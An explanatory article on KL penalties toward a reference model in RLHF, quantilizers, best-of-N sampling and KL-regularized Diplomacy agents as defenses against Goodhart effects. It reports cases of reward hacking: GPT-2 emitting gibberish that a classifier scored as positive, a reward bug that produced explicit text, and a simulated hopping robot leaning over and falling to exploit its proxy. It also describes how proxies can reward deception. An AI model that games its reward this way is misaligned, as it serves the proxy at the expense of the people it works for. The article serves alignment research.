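# KL penalties toward a reference model as a defense against catastrophic Goodhart effects

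## Proxy rewards, reference models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a program gives the result a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Nobody can write down the score they really want for a task like "summarize this post well", so developers train on a measurable substitute, called a proxy. Proxies have errors, and a system that optimizes hard enough tends to find them. A common defense is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward during training when the system behaves differently from a fixed reference model, usually one that learned to imitate human writing. How well this works depends on how large the proxy's errors can get, how good the reference model is, and how the difference in behavior is measured.

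### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The wording most people quote is from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

School tests are a familiar case. In the 1990s Texas tied rewards and sanctions for its schools to a state test, and scores rose sharply. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those scores with a national test that carried no such stakes. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. The children probably did read somewhat better, but more than half of the apparent gain did not appear on the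 national test. Some of the gap may exist because the two tests don't cover exactly the same skills. The problem has also persisted. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate that state tests since 2009 have overstated the national trend by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, and teaching to the test is one of several possible reasons.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the situation as a sum:

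U = V + X

The true utility V is how good an outcome is by the designers' real standard. The proxy reward U differs from it by an error X, so U = V + X. In Texas, U is the state test score, V is reading ability, and X is everything else that moves the score, such as practice with that test's question formats. Before anyone optimizes, U can be a good guide to V because X is usually small. But selecting for high U selects for cases where V or X is high, and U alone isn't enough to tell which. If X is easier to increase than V, most of the gains in U will come from X. In reinforcement learning, gaining proxy reward through behavior that doesn't serve true utility is called reward hacking.

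### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The KL penalty became standard as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In an early OpenAI experiment that illustrates these steps, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020).

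They began with a model trained to predict the next word fragment in a large body of text, then trained it further on summaries written by the posts' authors. The resulting model imitates human summaries, including bad ones. Such a model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer in each situation. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference policy, π₀.

Labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons, each time picking the better of two summaries. From these, a second network, the reward model, learned to give each summary a score U, the proxy reward, such that the difference between two scores matches the log odds that a labeler prefers one summary to the other. A 1-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 3-point lead to 95%.

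In the last step, a copy of the reference model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the copy more likely to write summaries that score well. This copy is the trained policy, π.

A reward model can fit its training data accurately and still misjudge what people want, because the human labels can themselves be wrong. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labelers preferred their model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that labelers were treating copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

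### The penalized objective

With the penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

E[U] is the average proxy reward of the policy's answers, KL(π‖π₀) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, without the KL penalty, rewarding it for continuing passages from novels in a way that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. The model answered quite different passages with the same gibberish ("sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"), which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. A coding bug in the same project showed that a model can produce unwanted text even when the penalty keeps it coherent. The bug reversed the reward while still holding the model close to natural language. Whatever the prompt, the model wrote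 coherent but sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate lowest.

The KL penalty comes from control theory. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a melody-writing network on rules of music theory and penalized it for diverging from a frozen copy of itself, partly because designers often can't fully trust the rewards they write by hand. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty with reward models learned from human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues kept it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to the texts the reward model was trained on.

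### What KL divergence measures

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two policies is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all answers y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, or how many times likelier the answer is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. KL is the average of the log-ratio over what the trained policy actually does. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

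If the reference policy answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and training moves it to an even split, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. For a policy that always answers "no", the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. In general, if a policy produces only answers from a set that has total probability p under the reference policy, and keeps their relative proportions, the divergence is ln(1/p). Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats in their human-labeled sentiment runs, on continuations of 24 word fragments. That's enough to restrict a policy to a set of continuations that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 tries.

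However, a policy can occasionally produce behavior that is rare under the reference model without adding much KL divergence. Giving a one-in-a-million answer every time adds 13.8 nats, while giving it 1% of the time adds about 0.08.

### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(U/β), then divides by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* into the definition of KL turns the objective into β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so the maximum is at π = π*. Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference" in his lecture notes, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

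An invented example has three possible answers: an ordinary one, a good one, and a hack that the reward model badly overrates. At β = 2, the multipliers are e^0.5 = 1.65, e^1 = 2.72 and e^2.5 = 12.2. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.989, 1.060 and 0.122, and dividing each result by their sum, 2.171, gives the column for β = 2.

| | V | X | U | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
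| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 45.6% | 1.8% |
| Good answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 39% | 48.8% | 8.7% |
| Hack | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1% | 5.6% | 89.5% |
| Average U | | | | 1.43 | 1.71 | 4.67 |
| Average V | | | | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| KL in nats | | | | 0 | 0.08 | 3.83 |

At β = 2, true utility rises slightly because the good answer gains more probability than the hack does. At β = 0.5, the hack dominates, and true utility falls far below its starting value while the proxy reward more than triples. The change is abrupt because the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of the hack relative to the ordinary answer by 7.4 at β = 2 and by almost 3,000 at β = 0.5.

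A one-point increase in V raises the factor exp(U/β) exactly as much as a one-point increase in X. Only the other factor, π₀, can protect against the error, so the safety argument for the penalty depends on π₀ being small for bad answers. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

The formula describes the policy that training moves toward, but training may stop before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained policies and the theoretical optimum after two million training episodes, though longer training largely closed it.

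### Which direction of KL

KL is not symmetric. In the yes/no example, KL(π‖π₀) was 0.51 nats, but KL(π₀‖π) is 0.37. RLHF uses KL(π‖π₀), the "reverse" KL, which averages over the trained policy's own answers, partly because training generates those answers anyway. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses "forward" KL because it trains on stored answers instead of fresh ones.

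The direction of the KL penalty also determines which changes it penalizes most. Reverse KL is large when the policy favors answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, and infinite if it ever gives an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy. Forward KL is infinite if the policy drops an answer that the reference policy gives. Collapse onto an answer that was already common adds only a small reverse KL penalty. If the reference policy answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, a policy that always answers "yes" has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes collapse onto a single kind of answer as carrying no penalty under reverse KL. A dropped answer does contribute zero to the sum, but its probability has to move to other answers, which makes the total greater than zero.

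Reverse KL is more useful than forward KL for catching reward hacks. Suppose a policy gives some bizarre answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Forward KL is then at most about 0.01 nats, however bizarre the answer. Reverse KL keeps growing as the answer gets rarer under the reference policy, but only logarithmically.

### Penalties, budgets and early stopping

A KL penalty sets the coefficient β on divergence from the reference model without directly limiting that divergence, while a hard budget caps the divergence and maximizes reward within the cap. When the cap binds, some value of β gives an optimal policy whose divergence exactly equals it, so the optimal policies under both methods have the same exponential form.

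A KL penalty with a fixed β and a hard KL budget respond differently when the reward changes. If the hack's score in the table rises from 5 to 10 and β stays at 2, the hack's share rises from 5.6% to 42% and the divergence from 0.08 to 1.28 nats, because the higher reward offsets a larger penalty. Under a hard budget of 0.08 nats, the hack's share could not exceed about 7%, however highly the reward model scored it.

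Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds ended up at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, which made the runs hard to compare. So in some experiments they set a target KL and used a controller that changed β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below.

Early stopping does not change the training objective. Developers monitor the policy's divergence from the reference model, or some independent measure of quality, and halt training when it passes a threshold. This limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but the final policy depends on the path the training algorithm took and may not be the best one at that distance.

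### Heavy and light tails

In the table, the hack's error was 5 and its probability was 1%. More generally, the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger, across answers drawn from the reference policy. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, Kwa and colleagues call X heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0.

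The normal distribution, or bell curve, is light-tailed. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws, 5 about once in 3.5 million, and 10 about once in 10²³. A power law in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ exceeds 3 once in 27 draws, 5 once in 125, and 10 once in 1,000. Doubling the threshold always divides this probability by 8, so extreme values never become negligible the way they do under the bell curve.

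The tilt formula gives very different results in these two cases. If the proxy reward follows that bell curve under the reference policy, multiplying by exp(U/β) shifts the curve up by 1/β and produces a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats. A policy can therefore gain 2 standard deviations of reward with 2 nats of divergence, but needs 8 nats to gain 4. If the reward follows the power law, the exponential grows faster than the tail shrinks, so the total Z is infinite for every β and no best policy exists. The proof that a small limit on KL divergence can fail starts from errors with this kind of tail.

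A reward model that reads answers of limited length can produce only finitely many scores, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

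## The argument that staying near a trusted policy is safe

A language model that imitates people mostly does ordinary things. Optimists about the KL penalty argue that training can only reweight what the model already does, and that the penalty subtracts reward for each nat of divergence from the original model. They conclude that the trained policy should stay about as safe as the model it started from, even if nobody has found the errors in the reward model. This argument requires that the reference policy is safe and that a small KL divergence preserves its safety.

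### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the best policy under a KL penalty has this form. The reference policy π₀ is the prior, exp(U/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution, or posterior.

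The match is exact if the rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, which doesn't change π*. Then exp(U(y)/β) lies between 0 and 1, so we can treat it as the probability that answer y is acceptable. Bayes' rule gives π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β)/Z as the probability of answer y, given that it is acceptable.

This reading explains why the penalty keeps a model's writing fluent and varied. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues also note that maximizing reward without the penalty produces degenerate text, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution.

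The safest kind of update only filters out unacceptable answers. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's answers contain curses, and developers count those answers as unacceptable and all others as equally acceptable. The posterior is then the reference policy with the cursing answers removed. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02 nats, and each remaining answer becomes about 1.02 times as likely as before.

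A learned reward is weaker evidence than a reliable filter, and a low β overstates its strength. Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 raises exp(U/β) to the fourth power, as if four independent judges had given the same score. This counts any mistake in the score four times, whereas four independent judges would seldom share one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is "always a proxy for the underlying task preferences" and that policies can exploit its errors. They take the reward model as given, so their argument supports the form of the penalty but doesn't show that the posterior is safe.

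### A guarantee for light tails

Korbak and colleagues did not explain why average reward tends to rise with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that average reward can rise no faster than this if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's.

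The result follows from the formula for the best policy. The penalized objective E[U] − β·KL can never exceed β·ln Z. For a sub-Gaussian reward with scale σ (the standard deviation, for a bell curve), β·ln Z is at most the reference policy's average reward plus σ²/(2β). Any policy's gain over the reference is therefore at most β·KL + σ²/(2β), whatever β is. Choosing the β that makes this smallest gives

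E[U] under π − E[U] under π₀ ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

Replacing U with −V in the same inequality shows that average true utility can't fall by more than σ·√(2·KL), where σ is now the scale of V. The largest possible fall is 0.2σ at 0.02 nats of divergence and 1.4σ at 1 nat. The limit applies to every policy at a given divergence, however bad the proxy is.

This inequality is the best formal support for the optimistic view, but it depends on the distribution of bad outcomes under the reference policy. If true utility has a long tail of rare disasters, σ may be very large or may not exist. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that true utility will rise. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a high proxy reward without improving true utility.

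### Comparison with best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy further. The reference policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (posting as Buck, 2022) is pessimistic about RLHF with unaided human raters as a complete safety plan, because raters who misjudge an answer can end up rewarding deception. In the comments, though, he defended the KL penalty against a narrower objection from the commenter davidad, who had argued that people approve of impressive-sounding confabulations more than of "I don't know". Sounding well reasoned and being well reasoned tend to go together in human writing. In davidad's view, reinforcement learning breaks that correlation by optimizing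 directly for what sounds good, while filtering finished answers preserves it.

Buck replied that, as far as he could tell, KL-penalized training "doesn't generally induce more causal Goodhart problems than best-of-N selection does". "Causal Goodhart" is the failure davidad described, in which a proxy and a goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Buck said he might be wrong, and later narrowed the claim, saying that which method does worse at a given reward depends on how scores and true utility are jointly distributed.

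The formulas support this argument on an important point. Both methods choose answers using only each answer's score and its probability under the reference policy. They therefore change how often each score comes up, but not the relative odds of answers with the same score. If half of the reference policy's answers that score 4 are true, half of the answers that score 4 will still be true under either method.

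Real training may not reach that ideal policy. In the same discussion, Sam Marks described a toy model that mixes three skills, which are giving answers that are both true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. Rewarding persuasiveness can shift all the weight to the third skill if that is the most efficient way to persuade, while filtering the original model's answers for persuasiveness would still favor true ones. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that the toy model isn't flexible enough to produce the filtered distribution, and that under a KL penalty only this kind of limit could cause the mismatch.

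The two methods differ more when one answer is wildly overrated. The commenter LawrenceC imagined a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If all are equally likely under the reference policy, keeping only sentences that score above 99 gives the adversarial one a chance of about 1 in 10,000, and best-of-100 gives it about the same chance. Under a KL penalty, the adversarial sentence gets about half the probability even at β = 7,200, where the penalty is so strong that the relative odds of normal sentences change by at most 1.4%. No β improves the normal sentences much without giving almost all the probability to the adversarial one.

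Best-of-N avoids this because it uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being chosen can't exceed N times its reference probability.

The divergence of best-of-N is also easy to work out. Let u be the share of reference answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). That is also the density ratio, so the KL divergence is the average of ln N + (N−1)·ln u. For the highest of N draws, ln u averages −1/N, which gives

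KL = ln N − (N−1)/N

This comes to 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.40 for N = 10 and 3.62 for N = 100.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. For a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The error is small when repeated answers are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, or 0.02 nats for N = 100 and δ of one in a million. Mroueh extended the upper bound to continuous outputs and showed that the formula is exact when every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

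### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a decision rule, the q-quantilizer, around this kind of cap on probabilities. It ranks the reference policy's actions by expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1). If the reference policy chooses each action as often as a human would, the quantilizer is, in the words of MIRI's *New paper* (2015), "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer".

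To see how much harm a quantilizer can do, let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative. The quantilizer divides the reference probability of each action in the top fraction by q, and gives every action below it zero. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left. So no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier, as Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Multiplying by the harm of each action and adding up gives

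E[c] under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E[c] under π₀

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability for action a. A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the reference policy's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Nobody has to know what the harm is, or say so in the reward.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee earns more proxy reward. For the guarantee to cover every possible kind of harm, it must cover a harm that only one action causes, so no action's probability can exceed 1/q times its reference value. The quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under this cap because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities sum to one.

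The previous section's invented example, in which the hack is worth 0 but scores 5, shows the effect of the cap. The last column shows the policy with the most proxy reward at the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, which corresponds to a β of about 0.9.

| | Reference policy | Best of 10 | 0.1-quantilizer | Highest reward at the same KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 60% | 0.6% | 0% | 22.5% |
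| Good answer | 39% | 89.8% | 90% | 44.7% |
| Hack | 1% | 9.6% | 10% | 32.8% |
| Average U | 1.43 | 2.28 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Average V | 1.38 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.12 |
| KL in nats | 0 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Largest density ratio | 1 | 9.6 | 10 | 33 |

At the same divergence, the quantilizer raises true utility, while the KL-optimal policy lowers it. Best-of-10 behaves almost exactly like the quantilizer. Buck's comparison fails in this example because the hack's score is far above the other scores, and only the KL-optimal policy depends on the size of that gap.

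Carey restates the guarantee in terms of the proxy reward's error. If the proxy reward is never lower than the true reward, and exceeds it by k on average under the reference policy, then it exceeds it by at most k/q on average under a q-quantilizer. In the table, k is 0.05 and the quantilizer's average error is 0.5, which equals this bound.

This guarantee disappears if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit. Large underestimates can then cancel large overestimates in the average, so k looks small even though the top-ranked actions are badly overrated. Carey shows that if the errors are unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee.

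Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In one task, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, so a reinforcement learning agent leaned over and fell. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a driving task and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and it covers an ideal quantilizer, which a network trained on part of 380 recorded games only approximates.

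Repeated decisions also weaken the protection. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses ten actions in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times more likely than it was under the reference policy. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the increase for any plan to a factor of 10, but requires ranking the plans in advance.

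The cap also limits rare good behavior. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. If it learns a reference policy by imitating human solutions, that policy will usually fail, and so will a quantilizer built on it. If the reference policy succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds at most once in 10,000.

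### What one nat allows

Suppose the reference policy does something disastrous once in a billion answers. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of answers has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so a divergence of 1 nat means q = 1/e, or about 37%. That quantilizer can make the disaster at most e times as likely, or about 2.7 in a billion. Best-of-6 sampling also diverges by just under 1 nat, but it can raise the chance to at most 6 in a billion.

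A general policy at the same distance can do far more damage. Raising an event from probability p to s, while keeping everything else in proportion, produces a divergence of

s·ln(s/p) + (1−s)·ln((1−s)/(1−p))

If the reference policy causes the disaster with probability p of one in a billion, another policy can cause it with probability s of about 5.9%, or roughly one answer in 17, and still be only 1 nat from the reference. At 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues allowed in some of their runs, the highest possible probability of disaster is about 22 in a million for a quantilizer and 52% for a general policy.

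A KL-penalized policy will shift toward a disastrous answer if its reward is high enough. Since ln(10⁹) is 20.7, an answer with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model gets about half the probability under the penalized policy when it scores 20.7β more than everything else. An answer a thousand times rarer would only need to score another 6.9β higher.

The light-tail guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it depends on σ, which developers would find hard to estimate. If the disaster lowers true utility by L, its standard deviation is only about L/32,000, but the inequality requires a σ of about L/6.4. Someone estimating σ from a million samples would almost certainly see no disasters and underestimate it badly.

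Developers usually average the KL divergence over many prompts. An average of 1 nat could mean 100 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. On that 1%, the policy could do almost anything the reference policy is capable of.

The argument that staying near a trusted policy is safe requires a limit on how much more likely the new policy can make any answer, as well as a safe reference policy. KL divergence alone doesn't provide that limit, but a bounded reward can. If scores vary by at most R, the best policy under a fixed KL penalty coefficient β makes no answer more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This limit grows exponentially as 1/β rises, so developers who lower β to get more reward soon lose the protection.

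Another way is to change how the penalty measures distance. Rényi divergence is a family of measures whose parameter α controls how much the largest density ratios count. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that α = 1 gives KL divergence and the exponential policy, while an infinite α penalizes the largest density ratio and produces a quantilizer.

### Whether web text is worth staying close to

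Buck also called the KL penalty "kind of unprincipled", and penalizing distance from a model of web text can look like a hack. Developers who want truthful answers could reward truthfulness, and those who want ten different drafts could reward variety. How often phrases appear on the internet isn't a natural standard for either. For a system that makes decisions, the best action is usually the one with the best expected result, not a random draw from things people have written.

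LawrenceC replied to Buck that the penalty is "our way of encoding that the base policy is relatively reasonable". It lets developers treat extreme departures as suspect without specifying what people value. That matters if feedback never becomes good enough to recognize a true answer to a hard question, because developers then can't write a better reward. Staying close to the base policy also has a clearer purpose when the goal is a model that predicts or describes the world, because training with the penalty keeps the model's existing knowledge and updates it on the feedback. Korbak and colleagues add that a full distribution of answers lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

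These replies justify staying close to a reasonable policy, but a model of web text may not be one. Korbak and colleagues themselves note that language models reproduce offensive, biased and dishonest writing from their training data. A penalty for leaving that distribution also makes its common faults harder to remove. If 5% of a model's answers to medical questions contain bad advice, a policy can give only bad advice at a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, from that model.

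*Quantilizers and Generative Models* sets a stricter condition, which is that developers should be able to sample from the base distribution many times without ever getting a bad output. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution, so the usual substitute is a model trained on human actions, which may differ from real human behavior where it matters most. The substitute is also hard to test. To keep disasters below one in a million with a 0.01-quantilizer, the reference policy's own rate has to be below one in 100 million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300 million samples without a single disaster, and someone has to be able to tell whether each sample is a disaster.

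## Diplomacy agents held close to human play

The KL penalty's clearest success comes from the board game Diplomacy, played against people. An agent in such a game has a practical reason to stay close to human behavior, because the other players plan around what humans usually do.

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. They usually need a neighbor's support to make progress, and a support order only works if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version, which all the experiments below use, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would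 average 1/7, or 14.3%.

### Why self-play fails with people

Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this in principle leads toward a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for a two-player version of Diplomacy. Its agent, DORA, learned without any human games and averaged 78%, after an adjustment for luck, in 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked one.

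In the seven-player game, by contrast, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%, below average. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORAs from two separate training runs also did poorly against each other, each scoring between 3% and 8% among six copies of the other.

This is probably because Diplomacy has many workable conventions. If two players want to attack a third, one has to move and the other has to support. Either player can take either role, as long as both follow the same arrangement. Each convention is an equilibrium, meaning no player gains by abandoning it alone. Self-play settles on one of them, and nothing in the score favors the one people use.

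Starting from human play helps, but the benefit fades with further training. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent whose networks were initially fitted to human games. Against six SearchBots, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates but 28.4% after 300,000. A penalty toward a fixed reference policy, by contrast, applies throughout training. In five games, *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) found that the reference policy, not the starting point, determined which equilibrium self-play reached.

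### A KL penalty inside the search

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the penalty while the agent was choosing its moves. Their method, piKL, uses a network that imitates human games as the reference policy π₀, which they call the anchor policy. Diplomacy has plenty of human games to imitate. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had already trained an agent on more than 150,000 of them.

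On each turn, the imitation network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a complete set of orders. A second network estimates the final scores for any combination of these actions. The program then looks for a policy for each player that maximizes the expected score minus the KL penalty.

It does this by simulating the turn many times. Each time, it draws an action for every player and updates Q(a), the average score that action a would have earned against the other players' draws so far. Each player's policy moves toward the same exponential tilt of π₀ as in RLHF, with Q(a) in place of the reward. But Q depends on the other players' policies, which the program is computing at the same time.

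Since scores lie between 0 and 1, small values of β allow strong optimization. If one action's expected score is 0.01 higher than another's, the tilt multiplies its odds relative to the other by 1.1 at β = 0.1, 2.7 at β = 0.01, and 22,000 at β = 0.001.

Jacob and colleagues tried several penalty strengths, measuring how often each version predicted the orders in 226 human games and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. At β = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as high. At β = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy. So a mild penalty made the agent more human-like and slightly stronger. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the version with β = 0.001 averaged a score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9% for the imitation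 policy, so most of the improvement over imitation came from search itself.

They also proved that the divergence from the reference policy can't exceed the maximum score divided by β. For a maximum score of 1, that bound is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, which is far too loose to explain why the agents stayed human-like.

In chess, an intermediate penalty gave the best predictions of human moves. A network that imitates players with ratings from 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves without search. Adding search raised this to 54.3% with a moderate penalty but lowered it to 52.4% with the weakest penalty tested. Strong players plan ahead, and a network that only imitates moves captures this planning poorly, so limited optimization brings its play closer to theirs.

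### Different penalties for different players

People vary in how well they play, and a single β can't represent both a careful expert and someone who blunders. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single β with a distribution. In each round of the search, every player draws a β from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A player with a high β acts much like the imitation policy, while one with a low β mostly pursues score.

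Suppose two moves are equally common in human play, but one has an expected score 0.1 lower. With β fixed at 0.01, the search gives the worse move a probability of about 0.005%. With the four values mixed equally, it gives that move about 6.7%, nearly all of it from players whose β is 0.1. Mixing the values therefore makes the search account for mistakes that would have almost no probability under a single low β.

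The researchers then used this search in self-play training, where copies of the agent play each other and choose their moves with the search. One network learns to predict the resulting scores and another learns to propose the actions that the search favors, while the reference policy stays frozen. The reference policy was trained on about 46,000 games from the site webdiplomacy.net, using only moves by the better-rated half of players. There were two versions of the trained agent, which was called Diplodocus. During training, players in Diplodocus-High drew a β of 0.01 or 0.1, and those in Diplodocus-Low drew 0.0001 or 0.1.

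In actual games, both versions choose their own moves with β = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when they use 0.01 for more varied and human-like openings. At 0.0001, an advantage of one percentage point multiplies an action's odds by e^100. The penalty therefore barely restrains the agent's own choice among the candidate actions, and mainly affects how the search predicts the other players' moves. Diplodocus still stays near human play because it considers at most 30 actions, which come from a proposal network that started as a copy of the reference policy and learned from both human-like and score-seeking players.

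The benefit depended on training with the penalty. The new search improved results slightly at most when used with networks that had only imitated people, but improved them a lot when used with the networks from self-play. Diplodocus-High also kept predicting human moves well as training went on, whereas agents trained without the penalty drifted away from human play.

### The human tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, with six people and no other agents in each game. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one opponent was an AI but not which one. The organizers paid participants by the hour instead of by results to discourage collusion.

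The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the four agents, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which adjust for opponent strength and starting country. The margins are one standard error.

| Agent | Players during training | Average score | Elo | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | All draw β = 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | All draw β = 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
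| BRBot | Agent has β = 0, others imitate people | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself, no human data | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

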